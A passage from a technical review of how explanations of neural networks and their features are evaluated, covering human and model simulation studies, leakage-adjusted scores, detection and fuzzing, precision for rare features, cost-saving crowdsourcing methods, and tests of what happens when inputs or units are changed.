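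The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of features and shows those with the largest weights. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction. The fifth method, the composite, combines the other four.

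The table shows the gains in percentage points. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy without explanation* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
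| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) showed significant gains at the usual threshold. Neither gain would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 20 comparisons. However, the margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

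Students gave the composite some of the highest ratings for both types of data, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that ratings didn't predict accuracy.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one of the hard questions shows. The classifier had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet", meaning that the classifier would probably judge similar reviews positive as long as they contained that word. But the edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. After seeing explanations, students answered this question correctly only 7 out of 13 times.

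### Heat maps and a control for effort

Hase and Bansal's students always answered without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to the gains. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by putting each participant in only one condition. They studied attribution maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision.

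In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images without heat maps. With the first five images, one group also saw attribution heat maps, another saw no maps, and a third saw maps that highlighted whatever was visually striking in the image, regardless of the classifier. If any heat map helps by making people look harder at the images, the third group should also do better than the group without maps.

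In one of the three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The last task used a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were ones it got wrong. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds for the best of the six attribution methods on each task.

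| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the classifier | Best attribution map | Gain over no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | +20.9 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% | +9.8 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | +0.1 |

The leaf maps have the highest raw score, but the husky maps have more than twice the gain. Choosing the best of six methods slightly inflates the gains, though three methods significantly beat the no-map condition on each of the first two tasks, and none did on the foxes. The unrelated maps didn't help much on any task, so the gains were probably not due to attention alone. Those maps lowered scores by only 3 or 4 points on two tasks and raised them by 1.6 on the other, which is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' general conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

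Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness automatically, by deleting the pixels that a map marked as important and checking how much the classifier's confidence fell. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. They suggest this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the classifier's output, but not which features it detected there. For example, a map might correctly highlight a fox's ears, but this doesn't help people much if both species have similar ears and the classifier relies on some detail of their shape. A gain of zero is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false.

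### What explanations do to trust

Kim and colleagues kept people from relying on prior knowledge in a different way. In their test, people used explanations to pick an image classifier's correct prediction from four options, and they scored about 40%. The photographs were mostly of birds that non-experts would struggle to identify, and the options didn't name the species. Without the explanations, people would have had no way to tell the options apart, so Kim and colleagues used the 25% guess rate as their baseline. That was reasonable here, but most matching tests can't do the same because their options are texts or photographs that people can judge for themselves.

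Accuracy varied widely between the methods in this average. When the classifier was right about the bird, people found the correct prediction 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, a popular kind of heat map, but 34% of the time with ProtoTree, which classifies images through a tree of comparisons with example image patches. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26%, about the same as guessing.

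In a separate task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. For the other three methods, they accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong predictions. People tended to accept the predictions, right or wrong. But the study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations increased acceptance.

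The BagNet results show that people can score low even when an explanation is faithful. BagNet makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map, and predicts the class with the highest total. The heat maps are therefore faithful by construction, and the map with the highest total always matches the prediction. Yet when people saw heat maps for four bird classes, they identified the model's prediction only 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. The maps probably looked too similar for people to see which total was highest.

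### Explanations that give away the answer

A large gain can also be misleading. Suppose a model must choose whether tired marathon runners are prone to passing out, death or exhaustion, and its explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can predict that the model chose "exhaustion" without learning how it decided. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

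Their adjusted score starts with a simulator, which is a person or a second model that tries to predict the first model's output. The simulator makes three predictions for each example: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain over the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, and take the average of the two:

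LAS = ½ (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples)

Suppose 90 of 100 examples leak. On those, the simulator gets 72 right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 20 points. On the other ten, it gets six right from the input and five with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. Its overall accuracy is 95% with explanations, 17 points higher than from the input alone, but LAS is only (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points.

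Adjusting for leakage changed the results substantially. On a set of commonsense questions, one method's explanations gave the simulator a raw accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people, but their LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. On another task, the same method reached 99.97% raw accuracy with a LAS of 4.3, about the same as human explanations. Crowd workers didn't correct for leakage either. Whether an explanation leaked was the best predictor of how highly they rated it.

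Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on the other task. Such high rates are a problem for LAS because it gives leaking and non-leaking examples equal weight, however few there are of either. If 97% of examples leak, the other 3% determine half the score. LAS also doesn't completely remove the effect of leakage. An explanation that only states the answer still raises the score on leaking examples whenever the input alone isn't enough to predict the output.

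Most of the scores came from a language model acting as the simulator. When three of the researchers took that role on 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated with the model's at 0.53, but gains on single examples correlated at only 0.29.

A feature description can similarly give away the answer if it quotes one of the texts. Suppose a description reads "travel writing, such as 'our week in a quiet fishing village'", and one of the two texts in the question contains that exact phrase. The rater can answer correctly by matching the words, and would do just as well if the description called the text "letters to a bank" and then quoted it.

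To apply the idea behind LAS, a researcher could have a simple program answer each question by choosing the text that shares the most words with the description. The researcher would then separate the questions the program gets right from the rest. Suppose the program is right on 30 questions out of 40. On those 30, raters get 28 right with the description and 18 without it. On the other ten, they get five right either way. The overall gain is 25 percentage points, but all of it comes from questions that can be answered by counting shared words.

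A description can share words with the activating texts without leakage, though. If a feature responds to the word "Dart", a faithful description will contain it, and so will the activating texts. It is safer to use question texts that weren't used to write the description, and then compare the original description with a paraphrase that contains no quotations.

### Programs in place of people

Adding a control group roughly doubles the cost of a study. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, suggest testing explanations on simulated users first. They train a program on the information that participants would get, with one version for each type of explanation and one for no explanation. If the program does no better with an explanation than without, people probably won't either.

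When predicting a classifier's output, a program trained on 16 examples scored 82.3% without explanations and 94.2% with LIME. The corresponding human scores in Hase and Bansal's study were 70.7% and 81.9%. The gains are similar, but the program was given the explanation of the example it had to predict. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test because LIME's weights nearly reveal the output, so some of the program's success may be due to leakage.

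Another task was to predict whether increasing one feature of an input would increase the model's output. With 1,000 training examples, the program scored 99.7% with LIME and 60.3% without explanations, while people scored 69.4% and 48.6%. LIME was the best explanation for both, but it raised the program's score by 39.4 points and people's by only 20.8. Chen and colleagues say that the program measures only how much predictive information an explanation contains, and that its score shouldn't be used to predict how well people will do.

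### Models that explain their own answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this kind of test for language models' explanations of their own answers. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and someone else uses the explanation to predict how the model would answer a related question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2023 study measured prediction accuracy only with explanations, and they add a baseline without them.

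They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related questions, mostly about people described by a few characteristics. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and the related question would describe a patient who differed in at most two respects. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. To compare cases with different baselines, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

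normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it)/(1 − accuracy without it)

The normalized gain is the guess correction from earlier, with the control score in place of the guess rate. For the descriptions that raised accuracy from 82% to 85%, it is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave normalized gains of 0.11 to 0.37. The average normalized gain by topic ranged from 0.06 for moral dilemmas to 0.43 for diabetes.

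Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave the "principle of not taking active measures" as its reason. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For Qwen 3 models, the normalized gain fell only from 0.342 to 0.312. Across the five model families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remainder, which was positive for every family, and take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The explanations behind that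 shared part could still be faithful, since a replacement may be true of both models if they reached the answer for the same reasons. However, the result means that a comparison with an ordinary control group, which sees no explanation, can't show whether the gain comes from knowledge of the model or from helpful remarks about the question.

The gain from an explanation also depends on who is predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge was already more accurate without them. In a smaller test with 50 starting questions, people also predicted more accurately with explanations. Experts may therefore gain less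 than beginners from the same explanation.

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. A language model judge tried to predict the exact answers of three other models. The table shows the range of gains across the three models, in percentage points.

| Explanation of the original answer | Gain |
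|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Justification written after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The same kind of evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Here too, most of the benefit of the reasoning carried over to other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy in predicting the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those models' own reasoning. One published example looks a lot like leakage. The reasoning includes the observation that the passage doesn't discuss an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. The judge correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer.

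All these tests use short answers that are easy to score. Limpijankit and colleagues extended the approach to generated text in 2025, but Mayne and colleagues still regard free-form text as an open problem for their own measure.

### Predicting an output and describing a unit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's internals help predict its outputs. The researchers first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

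In the control condition, the predictor saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In a second condition, it could also look up the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at chosen points in the text, each with a written description. Two other conditions used language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. None of the three tools improved predictions over the control, and the same was true with predictors from other companies and on a second target model.

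The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For one of the tools, a language model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

This doesn't show that the feature descriptions were false. A description can correctly state that a feature responds to variable names without indicating whether those names will make the model misread the code. The conversation may also contain most of what the predictor needs, so even a correct description would add little. The same description could raise accuracy a lot in a matching test, because the rater would only have to find the text that contains variable names.

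A model's account of its own answers might help people predict its next answer without correctly describing any internal unit, just as knowing that someone always orders fish can help predict their dinner without explaining how their brain works. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour and exclude claims about the model's internal computation. A description of a unit needs its own control, in which raters answer the same questions about that unit's activation without seeing the description.

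## Do matching scores agree with tests over all inputs?

An explanation can score well on a matching test and still poorly predict what a unit does on ordinary inputs. A matching question shows only a few inputs, at least one of which activates the unit, whereas most features of large language models are inactive on more than 99.9% of text. Predictive tests use more inputs than matching tests, but many also include far more activating text than a random sample would.

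### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, described near the start of this report, tests an explanation by having a model use it to predict a unit's activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 also predicted how strongly each neuron would respond to each token.

Predicting every token is expensive, so researchers usually use few texts per unit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the standard choice as a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. This mixture biases the score but makes it less noisy at the same cost.

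They proposed several tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model takes a description of a feature and five texts, and labels each text as activating the feature or not. For a description of the tight end position in American football, it should label a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski as activating and one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* as not activating. Any number of the five texts may be activating, so the model can't work by elimination as a rater can in a forced choice.

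In fuzzing, all the texts activate the feature, but some have the wrong words highlighted, and the model has to identify which texts are highlighted correctly. The description "articles about sport" might do well in detection, but it wouldn't help much in fuzzing if every word in the text is about sport.

Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 inactive and 100 activating texts, the latter made up of ten from each decile of activation strength. The typical description scored about 74% in detection and 76% in fuzzing, compared with 51% for random descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that their system is about 150 times cheaper than simulation and that these two approaches dominate current practice.

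The predictive tests don't fully agree. Across 600 features, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. Detection is the closest of the three to a matching test because both involve judging whole texts, so a matching score could agree well with detection but much less with simulation.

### Why matching mostly measures recall

The table for the "pets" neuron near the start of this report included two standard measures, recall and precision, without naming them. Recall is the share of activating inputs that an explanation covers. Precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the unit. The explanation "animal" had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

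Suppose a description covers a share r of the activating examples in a two-option test and a share f of the foils. The rater picks the option that fits the description, and guesses if both fit or neither does. The expected score is

score = ½(1 + r − f)

A random foil rarely fits a specific description, so f is close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on recall, r. If the test uses only top examples, r measures recall on those examples alone.

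Some studies have no foils. They show people a neuron's top images with a description and ask how well the two match. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this test measures only recall. It ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether other images that fit the description activate the neuron.

Testing a description only on top examples can also hide that it is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues studied a feature that responds to "buff" in many forms. A language model that saw only the top texts described the feature as the idea of a buffer that separates or protects things. A model that saw a random sample of activating texts also mentioned film buffs and Buffy the vampire slayer. The second description scored 93% in detection, compared with 74% for the first. On the top texts alone, the first would probably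 have scored at least as well.

Wider sampling can also make a description worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the description based on random examples was a vague remark about prepositions and articles and scored 54%, while the one based on top examples scored 89%.

### A feature active in one text out of a thousand

Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 texts. A rater using its description predicts that the feature is active in 90% of the texts that activate it and 5% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of both, the rater is right about 90% of the active texts and 95% of the inactive ones, or 92.5% overall. The formula above gives the same score for a two-option matching test.

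In 100,000 ordinary texts, the same rater would produce these results:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says yes | 90 | 4,995 |
| Rater says no | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 texts that the rater picks activate the feature, so the precision is 1.8%. Someone who used the description to search for such texts would find the feature inactive in 98% of the results. If π is the share of all texts that activate the feature, then

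precision = rπ/(rπ + f(1 − π))

The matching score can't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on π. The correlation between the rater's answers and the feature's activity does depend on π, falling from 0.85 on the balanced test to 0.12 on ordinary text.

Raw accuracy on ordinary text wouldn't be a good replacement. The rater is right on 95% of the 100,000 texts, but someone who always said no would be right on 99.9%.

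For even 50% precision, the rater could say yes to at most about 0.09% of the inactive texts. A test with 100 inactive texts can't measure a rate that low. If the true rate were 1%, about ten times too high, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms. So even detection, as Paulo and colleagues ran it, provides little evidence about precision for rare features.

The false alarms may also be rater errors. A careless click on an inactive text looks the same in the data as a click prompted by a description that is too broad.

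### Crowdsourcing over the whole range

The final version of the crowdsourcing study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), addresses both rare concepts and careless raters. It scores an explanation by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Paying people to label every image would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

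A small random sample wouldn't work. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 83% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws the most informative images more often. An image counts as informative if the neuron's activation and the concept's estimated presence are both far from their averages. The estimate comes from SigLIP, an inexpensive way to score how well an image fits a phrase.

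Each answer then gets a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. SigLIP's mistakes therefore make the result noisier but don't bias it. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over the whole collection so that every image can be selected. This method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

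The second technique pools the ratings with Bayes' rule. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept has a 5% chance of being in an image, and two of three workers say it is there. Two yes answers and one no multiply the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, so the probability rises from 5% to only 15%, even though a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes answers would raise it to about 66%. This method cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

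Together, the techniques reduced the estimated cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with explanations from five methods. For each explanation, three workers rated each of 180 images.

The table shows correlations averaged over the two networks. In the first column of scores, the starting probability for each image came from SigLIP. In the second, it was 5% for every image, so only the human ratings determined whether a concept was present.

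| Method | With SigLIP's estimates | Human ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations ranked first either way. It was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, though here it could use only one concept per neuron. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models and can write much more detailed descriptions, but they did no better than the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because these two methods concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more.

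The size of the lead is less certain. The winning method also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, so scores that rely on SigLIP may favour it. With human ratings only, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either network.

All the correlations are low, partly because some neurons have no good one-concept explanation. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates. By contrast, a ViT neuron that responds almost only to mountain goats had a correlation above 0.5.

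In an earlier study, people correctly matched photographs to units in ResNet-50 and ViT-B about 80% of the time. That study used different units and no written descriptions, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they don't contradict each other, because a high matching score can occur with a low correlation, as in the example above, where the score was 92.5% and the correlation was 0.12.

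### When the feature is at fault

A description can have low precision because the feature itself is unreliable. *C²R* gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't respond to "short" or "small", because more specific features respond to those words instead. The natural description, "words starting with S", then predicts activations that never happen.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measured how common this is without using descriptions. A language model read 15 examples that activate a feature and wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, which is roughly the precision a perfect description would have on such texts.

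The study looked at 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, of which 1,347 had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Of those 1,347, 82 responded to five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 responded to two or fewer. Chance may explain some of the 82. If every feature responded to 80% of such texts in the long run, about 44 of the 1,347 would still respond to five or fewer. Chance can't explain the 23, however, because fewer than one would be expected at that rate.

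Most of the features that scored well were therefore reasonably sensitive, but the interpretability score correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Larger dictionaries tend to score better on interpretability, but their features were less sensitive on average.

The researchers started with a random sample of 10,000 features. They removed those that were active too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened, which left 2,061. The results therefore don't cover the rarest features, for which precision is hardest to achieve.

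A matching test can't detect low sensitivity if it takes every right answer from texts that activate the feature.

### Can a program replace the rater?

To pick easy and hard units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a program they built as a general substitute for human raters. Their project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), calls the program's output the machine interpretability score (MIS). The MIS is the program's average probability of choosing correctly, calculated with the formula given earlier. The image similarities in that formula come from the DreamSim model.

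The score correlated strongly with the human scores from the nine-network study and reproduced their ranking of the networks. The successful predictions for new units, described earlier, are more convincing because correlations with old data can be misleading.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that using human raters would have cost about a billion dollars. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. During training of a ResNet-50, the score rose sharply in the first pass through the data, then fell steadily while accuracy improved.

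The program uses only the images that activate a unit most and least. If it can still predict human scores, then the visual similarity of those images explains much of how well people do. That makes the program a good replacement for raters in this test. It also suggests that the test measures whether a unit's extreme images look alike, which is very different from predicting its activation on all images.

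This matters if researchers optimize for the score. Zimmermann and colleagues had suggested that an automated measure could help train networks to be more interpretable. A network trained to raise its MIS might learn units whose top images look very similar but whose responses to other inputs are no easier to understand.

Something similar happens with text. Paulo and colleagues tested a small model that only measures how similar a description is to each text. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with detection scores, but only 0.33 with simulation scores. So the small model works best as a substitute for detection, the test that depends least on individual words.

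Other comparisons support using models to rank explanations or features. Claude and people mostly agreed on which features were easy in the odd-one-out test described earlier. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described what sets of synthetic images for 100 random features had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. All six raters gave the same method the highest score. But this was a small pilot, and a clear set of images may still misrepresent the feature.

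Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the crowd workers with SigLIP alone, and the error in the resulting correlations was only about 15% higher than in their human study. They tested this on ten neurons with fairly unambiguous ImageNet categories, which should suit SigLIP well. The crowd was also a fairly low standard to match, because the workers often disagreed with each other. Three of the researchers agreed much more when they rated images themselves.

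*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate scores when the raters are models, and suggests ways to remove the shortcuts or report them separately. So a high automated score doesn't prove that the rater used the explanation.

### Pairs of images that look alike

If similarity makes matching easy, one solution is to choose options that are similar to each other. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built such a test for sparse autoencoder features in two image networks. The two photographs in each pair are more alike, as the network represents them, than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. The test has 1,000 features for each network and image collection, with five pairs per feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, is asked to pick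 the image with the higher activation.

The table shows average accuracy over the two networks. The detailed collections contain only birds or only cars.

| Explanation | Detailed collections | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 60.6% | 72.6% |
| Top images | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Top and bottom images | 70.6% | 75.2% |

The scores were well above 50%, but for birds and cars, a written description closed only about a fifth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Scores were higher with images than with descriptions that the same model had written from them, so the descriptions lost some information. Bottom images helped a lot, perhaps because they show what a feature does not respond to.

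Gu and colleagues left out features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or that often responded to the background. They also took the higher-activation image in each pair from the top 15% of activations, so their test still doesn't cover all inputs. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the 80 to 90% that people achieved with photographs, because the rater, the units and the foils all differ.

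The test detected a difference that a common automated measure missed. On 200 bird features, descriptions based on both top and bottom images scored 67.3%, compared with 62.9% for those based on top images alone. Their CLIP scores, which measure how well a description fits the image regions where a feature is active, were almost identical, at 0.202 and 0.204.

### Two tests of the same descriptions

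Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They split the weights of a neuron in a language model into several directions, called channels, and gave each channel a description. In their matching test, a language model reads a text that strongly activates the neuron and picks the best explanation from five descriptions. The correct description belongs to the channel that best fits the text, and the four wrong ones come from other neurons.

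In their other test, a language model writes 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that don't, and the description passes if the first group activates the neuron significantly more. This test is closer to measuring precision, while the matching test mostly measures recall because it starts from activating texts.

For comparison, they ran both tests on sparse autoencoder features with two sets of descriptions, one from Neuronpedia and one they produced the same way as the channel descriptions. The ranges cover two layers in each of two language models.

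| Descriptions | Matched correctly | Passed the writing test |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 49–60% | 46–71% |
| Autoencoder features, Neuronpedia | 41–49% | 33–45% |
| Autoencoder features, new descriptions | 36–42% | 34–49% |
| Random baseline | 20% | 17–25% |

The channels scored highest on both tests in every layer. But the tests ranked the two sets of descriptions for the same autoencoder features in opposite order. In all four layers, Neuronpedia's descriptions did better on the matching test and the new ones did better on the writing test. The gaps are only 1 to 7 points, so this is modest evidence, but it fits the distinction between recall and precision. Neuronpedia's descriptions were based only on top-activating texts, which the matching test also uses.

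The choice of texts also affected a comparison by Avrahamy and colleagues of two kinds of whole-neuron description. One kind was built from channels, and the other from top-activating texts and the words that the neuron's weights favour. A language model judged the two about equally good on the 100 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, but judged the channel-based descriptions clearly better on texts ranked between 100 and 500. A matching test that used only the strongest texts would have missed most of this advantage.

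### Do people write worse explanations?

Avrahamy and colleagues mention in passing that one automated method's descriptions had scored higher than human-written ones on automated metrics. The obvious interpretation is that language models are better at writing these descriptions. They can read more examples than a person would have patience for, and small details may help predict activations.

However, that method generates several candidate descriptions and scores them with a simulator, so its output is selected to do well on this kind of metric. The human writers may not have had the same opportunity to revise. A description that helps a language model predict activations may also be less helpful to a person, who might prefer a short phrase to a long list of cases. The result also doesn't always hold, since Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by a person and by two language models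 scored about the same.

A matching test with both kinds of description could help settle this. If people did better with the human-written ones, the automated metric would be measuring something other than usefulness to people. The same participants could also judge images or texts from the whole activation range, which would show directly how well matching scores agree with predictive ones. The method in *Beyond Top Activations* costs $2.16 per explanation, which makes this affordable for image networks. Measuring precision for rare language model features would still require a great many inactive texts.

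## Do matching scores predict what happens when something is changed?

High matching scores seem to predict poorly what happens when a researcher changes something, although few studies allow a comparison. Reference images help people answer most ordinary matching questions correctly. But when people had to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, the same kinds of images raised their accuracy by only about 7 percentage points.

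Tests over a broad sample of inputs also leave this question open, because they measure only how a unit responds to unaltered inputs. An interventional test can change the input to see whether the unit responds to the property the explanation names, or change the unit to see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

### A feature for trade wars

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a language model feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Suppose a matching test asks raters whether the description "business competition" fits a report on rival takeover bids or a recipe. They will pick the report. But when researchers amplify the feature, the model writes about war, whereas a rater who knew only the description would have expected it to write about companies. The feature seems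 to promote the word "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which would explain both the inputs and the effect.

A unit can also lack the expected effect altogether, because later layers may not use its response. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that neurons explained by OpenAI's automated method lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their explanations.

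### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict the effect of changing an input. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel in Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square painted over in that square's average colour. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The rater had to pick the copy that activated the channel more strongly. If the channel responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy with the head still visible.

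The researchers wanted to test a common argument for synthetic images, that they separate the cause of a unit's response from whatever usually appears beside it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. If this is true, synthetic images should be especially helpful for predicting the effect of a change.

Each crowd worker answered 18 questions with one of five kinds of reference:

- synthetic images
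- strongly activating photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references at all

Altogether, 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers gave more than 12,000 answers, of which 7,350 remained after the quality checks. People scored 60 ± 3% without references, 67 ± 4% with synthetic images, and 66 or 67% with each of the other kinds of reference. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The margins are two standard errors, so the gain from synthetic images could plausibly be from 2 to 12 percentage points.

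Even the blurred photographs, which show exactly where the important patch is in each reference, helped no more than the others. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores, since the two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher. However, the control group may have been slightly different. Everyone else had to get a block of practice questions completely right before starting, but the researchers couldn't require this of the control group, who had no references to learn from.

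Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well someone could do with simple rules that ignore the channel. Two rules are each right about 63% of the time. One is to choose the copy in which the main object is less hidden. The other is to choose the copy whose square covers the less varied pixels, because a plain patch of blue sky is unlikely to matter much. People with reference images did only about 4 points better than these rules, which don't use those images. Two other rules, choosing the copy with an uncovered centre or with uncovered eye-catching areas, did no better. Of the rules that the researchers could compare with people's individual answers, the one about eye-catching areas agreed with them most, so people may have relied partly on what stood out.

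In ordinary matching, Borowski and colleagues' participants scored about 50% without references, 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Synthetic images therefore closed about 64% of the gap between the control score and a perfect score. In the covering task, they closed only about 18% of that gap, and photographs no longer had an advantage over them.

The covering task is harder, though. Ordinary matching shows two different photographs, one of which barely activates the unit. In the covering task, both options are copies of the same photograph, so the rater has to know which part of a dog matters, not just that the channel responds to dogs. The two copies also sometimes had fairly similar activations, which tended to make people do worse. The study covered few channels, all from one network, and scores varied a lot between them. For these reasons, the results don't show exactly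 how much less people know about causes than about examples, but they do suggest that people can learn enough from reference images to match photographs without learning which part of a photograph drives the unit.

### Changing one attribute at a time

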